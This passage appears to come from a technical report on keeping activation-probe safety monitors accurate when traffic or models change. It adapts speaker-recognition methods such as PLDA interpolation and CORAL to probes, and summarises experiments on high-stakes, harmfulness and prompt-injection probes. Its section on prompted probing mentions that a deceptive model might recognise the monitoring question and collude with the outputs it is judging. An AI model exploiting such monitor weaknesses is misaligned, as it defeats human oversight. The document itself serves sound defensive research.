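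B ← α[h²S + BW/(B + W)] + (1 − α)B_source, with h = B/(B + W)

and a matching one for W, with h = W/(B + W).

If the target's total variance in a direction is 10 and the source has B = 4 and W = 1, the updates with α = 0.5 settle at about B = 6.1 and W = 1.1. Swapping the source values of B and W swaps the results. Most of the extra variance goes to whichever part was larger in the source, so the method needs a source that shows which directions vary with the telephone and which with the speaker. Switchboard is well suited to this because it has almost four telephones per speaker.

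That assumption can fail. In the one-dimensional example, the source has B = 4 and W = 1, so the method would raise B to about 5.2 and leave W almost unchanged, even though the whole increase is in W. Borgström and colleagues also warn against setting α close to 1, because the source values constrain how the method divides the variance.

### The 2016 NIST evaluation

NIST's 2016 evaluation had both faults without any data being removed. The target set contained 2,272 recordings of 1,164 speakers, averaging about 1.9 recordings and 1.1 phone numbers per speaker. The test calls were in two languages other than English and came from unfamiliar telephone channels. Borgström and colleagues reduced α to 0.1 for this test.

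| Measure | No adaptation | Whitening | Point estimates | Supervised Bayesian | Unsupervised Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal error rate | 19.35% | 16.70% | 18.26% | 15.49% | 15.32% |
| detection cost | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 0.776 | 0.723 |

A system that rejects every pair gets a detection cost of 1, so the unadapted back end was useless where false acceptances had to be rare. The unsupervised method had the best results on both measures, but it removed only about a fifth of the errors. With the voice extractor of that time, a small set of unlabelled recordings couldn't make up for a new language and new channels.

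### Aligning covariances

Correlation alignment (CORAL) is a simpler way to use unlabelled data. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) introduced it and discussed examples from object recognition and the classification of product reviews. Applied to voice vectors, it has four steps:

1. Estimate the total covariance of the source vectors, C_s, and of the target vectors, C_t.
2. Whiten the source vectors by multiplying them by C_s^(−1/2). This rotates them to the covariance's main axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and rotates them back.
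3. Recolour them by multiplying by C_t^(1/2), which gives them the target's covariance.
4. Refit the back end on the transformed source vectors, using their original speaker labels.

*The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* (Lee, Wang and Koshinaka, 2018) applies the same transformation to the back end's matrices, so it doesn't need the source recordings. The new matrices are ABAᵀ and AWAᵀ, where A = C_t^(1/2)C_s^(−1/2). CORAL+ then adds two safeguards.

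The algorithm never reduces a variance. For each matrix, it finds coordinates in which the old matrix is the identity and the new one is diagonal. A diagonal entry below 1 marks a direction in which the variance has fallen, so the algorithm resets that entry to 1. It then moves the old matrix only part of the way toward the adjusted new one, 80% in these experiments.

Here is the calculation for two independent directions:

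| | Old B and W | Target's total variance | After whitening and recolouring | After restoring lost variance | After moving 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction 1 | 4 and 1 | 10 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 7.2 and 1.8 |
| direction 2 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |

A small target set can easily vary less than the recordings that come later. If the back end used the lower variance in direction 2, it would treat ordinary differences between those later recordings as evidence of different speakers. Keeping the old variance makes its scores less extreme.

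Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used vectors from a neural network and adapted to unlabelled sets of similar size from NIST's 2016 and 2018 evaluations. The 2018 set had less varied speakers and channels.

| Method | 2016 evaluation | 2018 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 9.94% | 7.47% |
| CORAL | 6.31% | 6.42% |
| CORAL+ without the rule against shrinking | 6.51% | 6.33% |
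| CORAL+ | 6.30% | 5.80% |

The rule lowered the error rate by 0.2 points on the more varied set and by 0.5 on the less varied one.

The order of operations can matter more than the choice of method. Speaker systems often project vectors onto fewer dimensions before scoring. In a later experiment on the 2016 data, *Generalized domain adaptation framework for parametric back-end in speaker recognition* reports an error rate of 4.03% for CORAL when the projection was computed from the original vectors, and 5.67% when it was computed from the aligned vectors. The second result is hardly better than the 5.84% without adaptation. Bousquet and Rouvier's *On robustness of unsupervised domain adaptation for speaker recognition* proposes a method that applies the rule against shrinking to the vectors themselves. Its error rate in the same experiment was 3.76%.

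### Labelled and unlabelled target data compared

*A Generalized Framework for Domain Adaptation of PLDA in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Okabe and colleagues, 2020) compared adaptation with and without labels on Tunisian Arabic calls from NIST's 2018 evaluation. The source set had 262,427 mostly English segments, including artificially altered copies, from 4,322 speakers. The target set had 13,451 segments from 188 speakers.

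| Back end | Target labels | Equal error rate | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| source only | no | 4.38% | 0.249 |
| target only | yes | 4.15% | 0.293 |
| CORAL+ | no | 3.95% | 0.217 |
| interpolation of source and target | yes | 3.58% | 0.195 |
| interpolation of aligned source and target, without shrinking | yes | 3.58% | 0.173 |

The target-only back end had the worst detection cost, although its data came from the right language and telephones. Its 188 speakers provided little information about how people differ, even after the researchers reduced the vectors to 150 dimensions. Aligning the source data without labels worked better than discarding the source, and combining labels with the source data helped further.

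The test set had only 25 speakers, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point could be due to chance. But the order was the same on the 2019 evaluation in the later paper: 4.53% for the source alone, 4.04% for the target alone, 3.34% for CORAL+ and 3.12% for interpolation.

The rule against shrinking also reduces the harm from a poor choice of α, with almost no change to the best result. *Generalized domain adaptation framework* varied α, the weight on the target-only back end, from 0 to 1 in several settings. The average detection cost ranged from 0.223 to 0.333 without the rule and from 0.224 to 0.268 with it. The benefit matters most to a developer who has no spare labelled data for tuning.

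### Do these lessons hold for current voice embeddings?

Developers now train voice extractors to place all recordings of one person close together. Many then drop the trained back end and use cosine scoring, which compares only the angle between two vectors. *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification* (Wang, Lee and Liu, 2022) found that this tight grouping makes conventional PLDA unnecessary. However, *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) points out that cosine scoring has no parameters to adapt. *Back-ends Selection for Deep Speaker Embeddings* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proposed, as a rule of thumb, using cosine scoring when training and test recordings match and PLDA when they don't.

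Current extractors still perform far worse on unfamiliar recordings. *Kiwano* (Rouvier and Bousquet, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for speaker recognition, reports tests of four extractors with cosine scoring. Error rates were 0.5% to 0.7% on a benchmark resembling the training data and 10% to 15% on CN-Celeb, a varied collection of Chinese speech. Some of that difference may be because CN-Celeb is inherently harder. The toolkit includes CORAL and CORAL+, but the paper doesn't measure how much they help.

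NIST's 2024 evaluation provides more direct evidence. It mixed telephone calls with sound from videos, in Arabic, French and English, and supplied only 20 development speakers recorded under the test conditions. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova et al., 2025) compared cosine scoring with a pairwise support vector machine, which is trained to score pairs of vectors directly. On unprocessed vectors from one extractor, the error rates were 16.2% for cosine scoring and 9.6% for the support vector machine. After corrections for language, gender and recording source, among other steps, the rates fell to 8.8% and 7.7%, so cosine scoring improved more but still had the higher error rate.

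The rule of thumb about PLDA did not always hold in this evaluation. With an extractor trained on a larger collection, PLDA had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 6.5% for cosine scoring and 5.0% for the support vector machine. So a trained back end can still be worth having, but it doesn't have to be PLDA, the traditional choice.

Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, adapted PLDA to the same kind of development set. Their best single system had an error rate of 2.6% on the 20 speakers used for adaptation, 5.1% when they adapted on ten speakers and tested on the other ten, and 4.4% on the evaluation itself. With so few speakers, testing on the ones used for adaptation gives an error rate that is far too low. When the team also used scores from the adaptation speakers to set the system's operating point, the detection cost rose to 1.04, above the cost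 of rejecting everyone, compared with 0.395 when they used scores from the held-out speakers.

Channel variety also remains important. In Villalba and colleagues' combined system, the detection cost was 46% higher when comparing a telephone call with a video soundtrack than when comparing two recordings of the same type, even though the training data contained plenty of both. Comparing recordings in different languages raised it by 12%. Neither NIST paper repeats the experiment with one phone number per speaker, so it is uncertain how much that restriction would affect current embeddings.

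### What carries over to probes

**Shrinkage towards the source** carries over most directly, and the few-label re-fit described earlier is one form of it. If the developer stored the class means and the within-class covariance, interpolation works as it does for speakers:

w = [αW_target + (1 − α)W_source]⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Estimating W may be easier for probes than for speaker recognition, which requires knowing which recordings share a speaker. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, the covariance of all the traffic is close to that of the harmless texts, so the developer can estimate W_target without labels.

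Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2) and both coordinates had a variance of 1 in the source data, but the first has a variance of 9 in new traffic. The old weights, in the ratio 1 to 1, now give an AUROC of 0.81. With α = 0.5, the ratio becomes 1 to 5 and AUROC rises to 0.93. This calculation assumes that harmful texts vary in the same way as harmless ones and that the class means haven't moved. That probes would gain in this way is an inference from the speaker results, so a developer would need to test it on labelled texts.

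In this formula, a direction with lower variance gets more weight, so the rule against shrinking variances stops a direction from gaining weight just because a small sample happened to vary little along it.

**Diversity matters more than volume** for probes too. The equivalent of a telephone might be a prompt template, a customer or the model that generated the examples. Suppose templates contribute a variance of 3 to an activation entry and individual texts a variance of 1. With n texts spread evenly over k templates, the error in a class average has a variance of

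3/k + 1/n

A thousand texts from one template give 3.001, while 20 texts from 20 templates give 0.20. If the harmful and harmless examples use the same templates in the same proportions, the template effects cancel when the developer subtracts one average from the other. But if each class has its own template, the probe partly learns to recognise templates, just as the speaker back end treated differences between telephones as differences between people.

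**Correcting the mean and covariance** is cheap for a probe. For a linear classifier, the developer can apply CORAL to the weights instead of the data, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) explains. To score target texts with the old probe, the new weights are

w′ = C_t^(−1/2)C_s^(1/2)w

Re-standardising, described earlier as a repair after model updates, is the special case that uses only each entry's variance. *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) describes the same range of corrections for a linear probe on images: matching the means, each entry's standard deviation, the full covariance, or a covariance with shrinkage.

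Estimating the full covariance takes far more data than the simpler corrections. The 2018 speaker experiment had 2,332 unlabelled recordings for 200 dimensions, or about 12 per dimension. At that ratio, activations with 4,096 entries would require almost 48,000 texts. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested CORAL on probes that predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be wrong. It used only 97 to 99 unlabelled prompts for activations with 2,560 entries. CORAL helped one version of the probe on consumers' medical questions, but raised the AUROC of a stronger version only from 0.689 to 0.697, which is within the margin of error.

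A test on audio deepfakes is closer to safety probing than speaker recognition is, because it uses logistic regression on fixed features to separate two classes. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (Thani, Singh and Singh, 2026) fitted a detector on one dataset and applied it to another. CORAL raised accuracy from 59.5% to 62.7%, while a detector fitted on the second dataset reached 96.2%. The paper's printed formula for CORAL multiplies the two covariance factors in an order that generally doesn't reproduce the target's covariance, so an implementation that follows it may understate what CORAL can do. Even so, the remaining gap is so large that slightly better alignment probably wouldn't close it.

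Whitening is riskier when the model has changed as well as the data. In Alpman and Altun's tests, rotations transferred probes better than maps with whitening and other flexible maps did.

### Where the comparison with speakers fails

A speaker recognition back end learns from thousands of speakers, each treated as a class. It estimates how speakers differ in general and applies that estimate to new speakers, so an error about one training speaker has little effect. A probe has only two classes and depends on the single difference between their averages, so an error in that difference isn't averaged out.

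Clustering is also less useful for probes. Groups of similar voice recordings usually correspond to people, but two groups of similar prompts might just be English and French, or code and prose. The old probe can suggest labels for unlabelled texts, but a new probe trained on those labels would inherit the old one's systematic mistakes, as happened with the old back end in speaker recognition.

With two classes, mismatched proportions also distort the total covariance, just as they distort re-centring. If a share p of texts is harmful and the class averages are a distance d apart, the variance along the line between them is

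W + p(1 − p)d²

In the earlier example with W = 1 and d = 3, a balanced training set has a variance of 3.25 in this direction, and traffic that is 1% harmful has a variance of 1.09. Matching the traffic's mean and covariance to the training set's would stretch the scores by a factor of 1.73 and shift them upwards, even though neither class had changed. The false-positive rate at the old threshold would rise from 1% to 30%. Matching the traffic to the harmless training texts alone would give a rate of 0.7%. Different class proportions may also have distorted the matching in the deepfake experiment, since one dataset contained about nine fakes for every genuine recording and the other had equal numbers.

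A more basic difference is that "same speaker" means the same thing in English and Arabic, and on any telephone, while what counts as high-stakes or deceptive can depend on the setting. Even a label with a fixed definition can have different causes. A model may answer a medical question wrongly because it lacks a fact, and a reading-comprehension question wrongly because it misread the passage. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, probes fitted on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.49 on general question-answering datasets, no better than guessing. Matching means and covariances can't supply the direction that predicts the label in the target data, so the developer needs labelled examples from the target.

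## Re-fitting a probe with a few labelled target examples

In Duan's tests, realignment repaired every probe that a model update had degraded, without using labels. New traffic and changes in what a label means are harder to handle, and usually require the developer to label some target texts. A few dozen labels are rarely enough to fit a good probe from scratch, so most methods combine them with the old probe.

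### Six ways to use the labels

In the table, w and b are the old probe's weights and offset, after any realignment. Σ_t sums over the labelled target texts and Σ_s over the labelled source texts.

| Method | New probe | Needed from the source |
|---|---|---|
| offset and scale | weights aw and offset ab + c, with a > 0 | old probe |
| target only | minimise ½‖w_new‖² + C Σ_t loss | nothing |
| pooling | minimise ½‖w_new‖² + C(Σ_t loss + r Σ_s loss) | labelled texts |
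| continued training | start from w and take a limited number of gradient steps on Σ_t loss | old probe |
| distance penalty | minimise (λ/2)‖w_new − w‖² + Σ_t loss | old probe |
| interpolation | W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where each average and the covariance equal α × target + (1 − α) × source | class averages and covariance |

Refitting the **offset and scale** is the recalibration described earlier. It takes the fewest labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't improve how the probe ranks examples.

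**Target-only** fitting ignores the old probe. At the minimum of its objective, the weights satisfy

w_new = C Σ_t (y − σ(s)) x

where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and σ(s) is the probability the new probe assigns to the text. With a very small C, the weights are small and every σ(s) is close to ½. If there are n texts per class, the sum then becomes (n/2)(μ₁ − μ₀), so heavily penalised logistic regression finds the mean-difference direction, the safer choice when labels are scarce.

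**Pooling** trains the probe on the source and target texts together, giving each source text a weight r so that a large source set doesn't outweigh a small target set. If there are ten times as many source texts as target texts, *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2009) suggests a weight such as r = 0.1, with the final value chosen by cross-validation. If the model has changed, the developer first has to run the source texts through the new one.

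**Continued training** and the **distance penalty** have much the same effect. With the penalty, the solution is

w_new = w + (1/λ) Σ_t (y − σ(s)) x

The correction is a weighted sum of the labelled target activations. A text that the new probe scores confidently and correctly has y − σ(s) near zero and contributes little, while one it still gets wrong contributes a lot. With 32 labelled texts, the correction lies in a subspace of at most 32 dimensions, and the old weights stay unchanged in all directions orthogonal to it. Plain gradient descent from w also adds only multiples of the target activations, and stopping early limits how far the weights move. *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017) describes a similar earlier method, the adaptive support vector machine, which adds a learned correction to the source classifier.

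Developers can borrow **interpolation** from speaker recognition. With only a few dozen labels, they would normally interpolate just the averages and take the covariance from the source or from unlabelled traffic.

These ideas are much older than language-model probes. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* cites experiments by Daumé III and Marcu on four datasets, in which keeping the new weights close to the source weights beat the simpler options, including pooling. A model with separate general, source-specific and target-specific parts did better still. The paper's own method gets a similar division by copying features, so that a source text enters as (x, x, 0) and a target text as (x, 0, x). The first block of weights captures what the two domains share, and the other two capture how each differs. But *CrossTrainer* (2019), which uses weighted pooling instead, notes that the copying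 method isn't consistently accurate.

### How many labels a new direction needs

A simplified model shows why target-only fitting can fail with few labels. Suppose activations have d dimensions, both classes have the same noise s in every dimension, and the class averages are a distance D apart. Each estimated average, from n texts, has an error with variance s²/n in every dimension. The estimated mean difference therefore has an error of 2s²/n per dimension, or 2ds²/n in total. Since this error is almost perpendicular to the true difference when d is large, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

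cos² θ = D² / (D² + 2ds²/n)

The ranking then follows from

AUROC = Φ(D cos θ / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With D = 3s, a perfect direction gives an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows what the estimated direction gives.

| Texts per class | d = 4,096 | d = 500 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
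| 64 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Real activations have thousands of dimensions but aren't equally noisy in all of them. For a mean-difference probe, the formula still works approximately if s² is the variance along the true mean difference and d is an effective dimension, the sum of the squared variances along the covariance's principal axes divided by s⁴. For example, if 50 of 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 1, the rest have a variance of 0.01, and the classes differ along the noisier ones, the effective dimension is 50 + 4,046 × 0.0001, or about 50. The low-variance dimensions add almost nothing because errors in their weights hardly change the score.

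Measured learning curves suggest that effective dimensions are small. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) fitted probes on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. The training sets had 10 to 590 generated conversations. The paper summarised each learning curve by its half-gain size, the number of texts that provides half of the eventual improvement. When the training and test texts were of the same kind, the median half-gain size was 7 to 11 generated conversations, or 9 to 17 real ones. If activations were equally noisy in all of Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, the simplified model would predict a half-gain size of about 240.

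Other kinds of training text can be much less useful. With mixtures of several kinds, the median number of examples needed for half the gain stayed at 22 for high-stakes and harmful conversations but rose to 164 for instruction-following. Probes can also keep improving after reaching half the gain. With 80 real conversations, AUROC was 0.02 below its value at the largest available training size for harmful replies, 0.06 below for high-stakes situations and 0.18 below for instruction-following.

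The simplified model leaves out several other things:

- It describes AUROC, and recall at a low false-positive rate suffers more from an imperfect direction. With d = 50 and 16 texts per class, AUROC is 0.95 instead of 0.98, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 49% instead of 75%.
- It assumes correct labels. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured difference between the averages shrinks by a fifth, and the same cosine takes about 56% more texts.
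- It treats texts as independent, which texts from a single template are not.
- It assumes balanced classes. With n positives and very many negatives, the error in the mean difference falls by up to half, consistent with the gains from extra negatives that Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found with one to ten positives.
- It ignores the covariance correction, which can raise the best achievable AUROC once there are enough texts to estimate it.

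The model also starts from nothing, whereas a developer usually has an old probe.

### What the old probe adds

The same model can include the old probe. Let b² be the squared distance between the old and new mean differences, and let v = 2ds²/n be the expected squared error of the new estimate. Interpolating with a weight α on the target gives an expected squared error of

α²v + (1 − α)²b²

which is smallest at

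α = b² / (b² + v)

The old probe should therefore get more weight when there are few labels or the change was small. Suppose d = 50 and D = 3s as before, the old direction is 40° from the new one, and the distance between the class averages is the same.

| Texts per class | Target only | Old probe | Interpolated | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.40 |
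| 64 | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.977 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.981 | 0.92 |

With 16 labelled texts per class, the old probe and the probe trained on those texts are equally good, and combining them is clearly better than using either alone. With four texts per class, the combination is only slightly better than the old probe, and with 256 it is barely better than the new one.

A developer doesn't know b² but can estimate α. The squared distance between the old mean difference and the newly measured one is b² + v on average, so

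α ≈ 1 − v / (measured squared distance)

with any negative result set to zero. The James–Stein estimator in statistics uses the same idea. The estimate of v needs only the within-class variances, which unlabelled traffic can often supply. Squared error counts every direction equally, however, and a probe's ranking doesn't, so a developer would have to test this rule on real probes before relying on it.

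### Adapting a high-stakes probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues measured how much labelled deployment examples help a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. They first trained the probe on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then adapted it to four datasets that differed from this training text: requests to a chatbot, tool use, medical records, and conversations between doctors and patients. For each sample size, they drew equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples and trained the existing probe on them for 20 more passes.

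| Labelled deployment texts | Mean AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 32 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 256 | above 0.97 | under 3% |

So 32 labels removed about a third of the ranking errors, and 256 removed more than two thirds. With 256, the probe also outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the best language model the researchers prompted to do the same job.

McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe trained only on deployment texts was far worse than one that also used the synthetic examples when there were few deployment texts, and still worse with 256. The simplified model also predicts that this gap narrows, but in its example the old probe contributes almost nothing by 256 texts per class. In the experiment, 256 was the total for both classes, and the synthetic examples covered many more situations than a single direction can represent.

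Pooling the synthetic and deployment texts worked slightly less well than continued training, possibly because the deployment texts had too little weight. McKenzie and colleagues included each deployment text five times, so 32 of them made up only 2% of the pooled training set, and 256 made up 14%. Weighting the two sources equally would have taken 250 copies of each of the 32 texts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pooling is worse when the weights are well chosen.

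The probes in this experiment used attention pooling or a similar weighted average. In a separate test, McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of the training set. These probes performed best only above a minimum amount of data, and simple averaging over tokens performed best on small sets. A developer with no old probe and few labels would probably do better with averaging.

GPT-4o also supplied the deployment labels. Its labels agreed with human ones 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% between human annotators, so a developer who can send traffic to another language model may not need many human labels. The adapted probe then learns to classify stakes as that model does, including its mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues report the adaptation results only as AUROCs, so it is unclear how much the extra labels would improve the unadapted probe's 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

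### What a transferred probe is worth in labels

If the old probe came from a different model, it must be mapped to the target model, using a map fitted on anchor texts, before it can serve as a starting point. Alpman and Altun estimated how many target labels a transferred probe replaces. On each of six target models, they fitted new probes with 4, 8, 16 and 64 labels, repeating each fit with 20 random draws. They took the better of the mean-difference and logistic probes for each number of labels, then interpolated to estimate how many labels a new probe needed to match the transferred one.

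Their main estimates and those from a second run differ somewhat. The AUROCs in the table come from the second run.

| Task | Transferred probe | New probe, 4 labels | New probe, 16 labels | New probe, 64 labels | Labels replaced, main estimate | Labels replaced, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.980 | at most 4 | 6 |
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 19 | 28 |
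| TruthfulQA | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 21 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 0.778 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.780 | 57 | 53 |

The number of labels that a transferred probe replaces depends on how quickly a new probe improves with more labels, as well as on how good the transferred probe is. On XSTest, the transferred probe ranks unsafe requests very well but replaces only about four labels, because four are already enough to train an excellent new probe. It is mediocre on MATH-500 but replaces more than 50 labels there, because a new probe improves slowly.

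The simplified model accounts for much of this difference. An AUROC of 0.98 on hh-rlhf corresponds to class averages about three standard deviations apart, and 0.78 on MATH-500 to about 1.1. The required number of texts is proportional to 1/D², where D is this distance, so the mathematics probe needs roughly seven times as many labels to estimate its direction equally well. The results with 4 to 16 labels on these two tasks imply effective dimensions well below 50.

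The estimates of how many labels are replaced are least precise where the learning curve is flat. On hh-rlhf, going from 16 to 64 labels raises AUROC by only 0.006, so an AUROC difference of 0.001 changes the estimate by about a quarter. Averaging transferred probes from several source models raises the estimates to 6 labels on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and more than 64 on the other two tasks.

Target labels can also help a lot while barely changing AUROC. On a prompt-injection dataset, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 85% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. A new probe trained on just 16 target labels had an AUROC of 0.995 but caught 94% at the same false-positive rate, and one trained on 64 labels caught 96.5%.

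### Anchoring a new probe to the transferred one

Alpman and Altun also combined the target labels with the averaged transferred probe, by fitting logistic regression with a penalty on the distance from that probe. They chose the penalty's strength λ by cross-validation on the target labels alone. They had decided in advance to count the method as a success if, with at most 16 labels, it beat both the new probe and the transferred probe by at least 0.01 AUROC on three of the four tasks. It beat both by that margin only on TruthfulQA, where its AUROC with 16 labels was 0.834, compared with 0.817 for the new probe and 0.822 for the transferred one.

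| Probe | XSTest | hh-rlhf | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transferred, no labels | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.822 | 0.781 |
| anchored, 4 labels | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.810 | 0.751 |
| anchored, 8 labels | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.812 | 0.759 |
| anchored, 16 labels | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.834 | 0.764 |
| anchored, 64 labels | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.880 | 0.793 |

An improvement of 0.01 was nearly impossible on two of the tasks, XSTest and hh-rlhf. The transferred probes for these tasks were already within 0.003 of mean-difference probes fitted with all available target labels, so gaining 0.01 would have meant beating those probes too. One success out of four is therefore weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems.

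But a few labels can make a good probe worse. With four or eight labels, the anchored probe scored below the unchanged transferred probe in seven of the eight combinations of task and label count. This is probably because of how λ was chosen. Cross-validation on four texts tests each setting on only one or two texts at a time, so the choice depends largely on chance. If the chosen penalty is too weak, the anchored probe moves far from a good starting point based on only a few examples. Anchoring was still safer than discarding the transferred probe. With four labels, anchored probes scored 0.012 to 0.136 higher than probes trained from scratch.

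On XSTest, the anchored probe became steadily worse as it received more labels from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful and harmless requests. Alpman and Altun train the probes on JailbreakBench and test them on XSTest. In a separate check on each model's own probes, increasing the training set from 50 to 200 texts lowered the AUROC of logistic regression on XSTest from 0.979 to 0.958, because cross-validation chose a weaker penalty as the data increased. The mean-difference probe stayed at 0.980. The anchored probe may have become worse for the same reason. Labels from the wrong collection can pull a probe away from a direction that already works, even if the developer carefully checks the probe on more texts from that collection.

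McKenzie and colleagues had better results from a small number of labels, probably in part because their starting probe had more room to improve, with an AUROC of 0.91, and their labelled texts came from the same datasets as the test texts. They also trained for a fixed number of passes, so they didn't have to use the few labelled texts to choose how far the probe should move.

### Matching the method to the number of labels

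A developer can't reliably choose between methods using a small labelled sample. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.90. An estimate from five positive and five negative texts has a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish the probe from one that ranks at random, but not from one with an AUROC of 0.95. With 32 texts of each class, the standard error is still about 0.04. The developer should therefore choose the method and the strength of its penalty beforehand, perhaps using an earlier update for which labels exist.

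The experiments suggest the following starting points for a label that is moderately easy to read. The counts are totals for both classes.

| Labelled target texts | Starting point |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 16 | keep the old or transferred probe and use the labels to check it |
| 16 to 64 | continue training briefly, or use a strong distance penalty |
| 64 to a few hundred | continue training for longer, or interpolate the class averages |
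| several hundred or more | fit on the target, adding suitably weighted source texts if they are available |

These ranges are approximate, and they are higher when the classes overlap more. On MATH-500, for example, anchoring beat the transferred probe only with 64 labels. The ranges are lower when the old probe is less useful on the target. If it ranks the labelled texts no better than chance, anchoring to it only slows the new probe's learning, and a mean-difference probe fitted on the target is a better start even with 10 or 20 texts.

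If only the scores have moved, refitting the offset and scale can be enough at any sample size.

### Asking the model a question first

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to make the concept easier to read from the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o. In their method, called prompted probing, they followed the text to be checked with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and fitted a probe on the activation of the last token before the answer. The question prompts the model to gather information about the concept into that token, which probably leaves less for the probe to learn from labels.

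Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probes were generally the most data-efficient method for detecting harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their advantage over ordinary last-token probes was largest with few labels. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and moved probes between multi-turn conversations and other text. In these tests, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes that performed equally well on familiar text.

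The same question can also serve as a monitor without any labels, by comparing how strongly the model favours "Yes" and "No" as its answer. This was a strong baseline, although probes with enough training data could beat it, especially at spotting incorrect answers. Labelled examples were more useful for fitting a probe than for adding to the prompt. Tillman and Mossing tried putting 1 to 32 of them in the prompt, which didn't help, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the answers worse.

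Prompted probing loses much of the compute savings of ordinary probes, because the model has to read each conversation a second time. Placing the question after the text reduces the compute needed to monitor several concepts, since they can all share that reading and differ only in the last few tokens. This worked almost as well as placing the question both before and after the text. Adding a question also changes the activations, so an old unprompted probe can't simply supply the starting weights.

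Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model might recognise the monitoring question and cooperate with the outputs it is supposed to judge. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to deceive its monitor. An ordinary probe adds no monitoring question for the model to recognise.

### Probing sparse features

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without concept labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one feature already represents violence, training a probe to pick it out takes few labels.

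Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about 512,000 features, with an average of 64 active per token. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted logistic regression on those. The resulting probes generally outperformed ordinary ones without a second reading of the text. The exception was sentiment, where the sparse-feature probe did worse with few labels, apparently because the last token already contained most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

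*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares methods at 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and finds that adding sparse-feature probes to the available options does not improve results on average when data are scarce. Taking the maximum over tokens may explain part of the disagreement with Tillman and Mossing, who found that this step was crucial for sparse features but reduced the performance of probes on raw activations. They also used a dictionary tuned on chat conversations from the model they were monitoring.

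Sparse features were also less dependable on new kinds of text. In two of Tillman and Mossing's four comparisons, they did worse on such text than ordinary probes that matched them on familiar text. Combining them with prompted probing brought no substantial further gain. Replacing the dictionary also takes a lot of training. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then tuned it on another 7.7 billion. The dictionary describes one model's activations, so a large enough update to that model could make both the dictionary and the probe out of date. It makes little sense for a developer with a few dozen labels and no suitable dictionary to train one to save labels.

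## Choosing which target examples to collect

Fifty labels can improve a probe a lot or hardly at all, depending on which texts are labeled. Labeling texts that the old probe already ranks correctly adds little, so a developer should first find out which changes in the traffic have reduced the probe's accuracy.

### A new language often costs little

Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and ran the probes on them without retraining. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic training conversations to natural ones reduced AUROC much more, by 6–13%. Labelling Indonesian chats would therefore address the smaller of the two drops.

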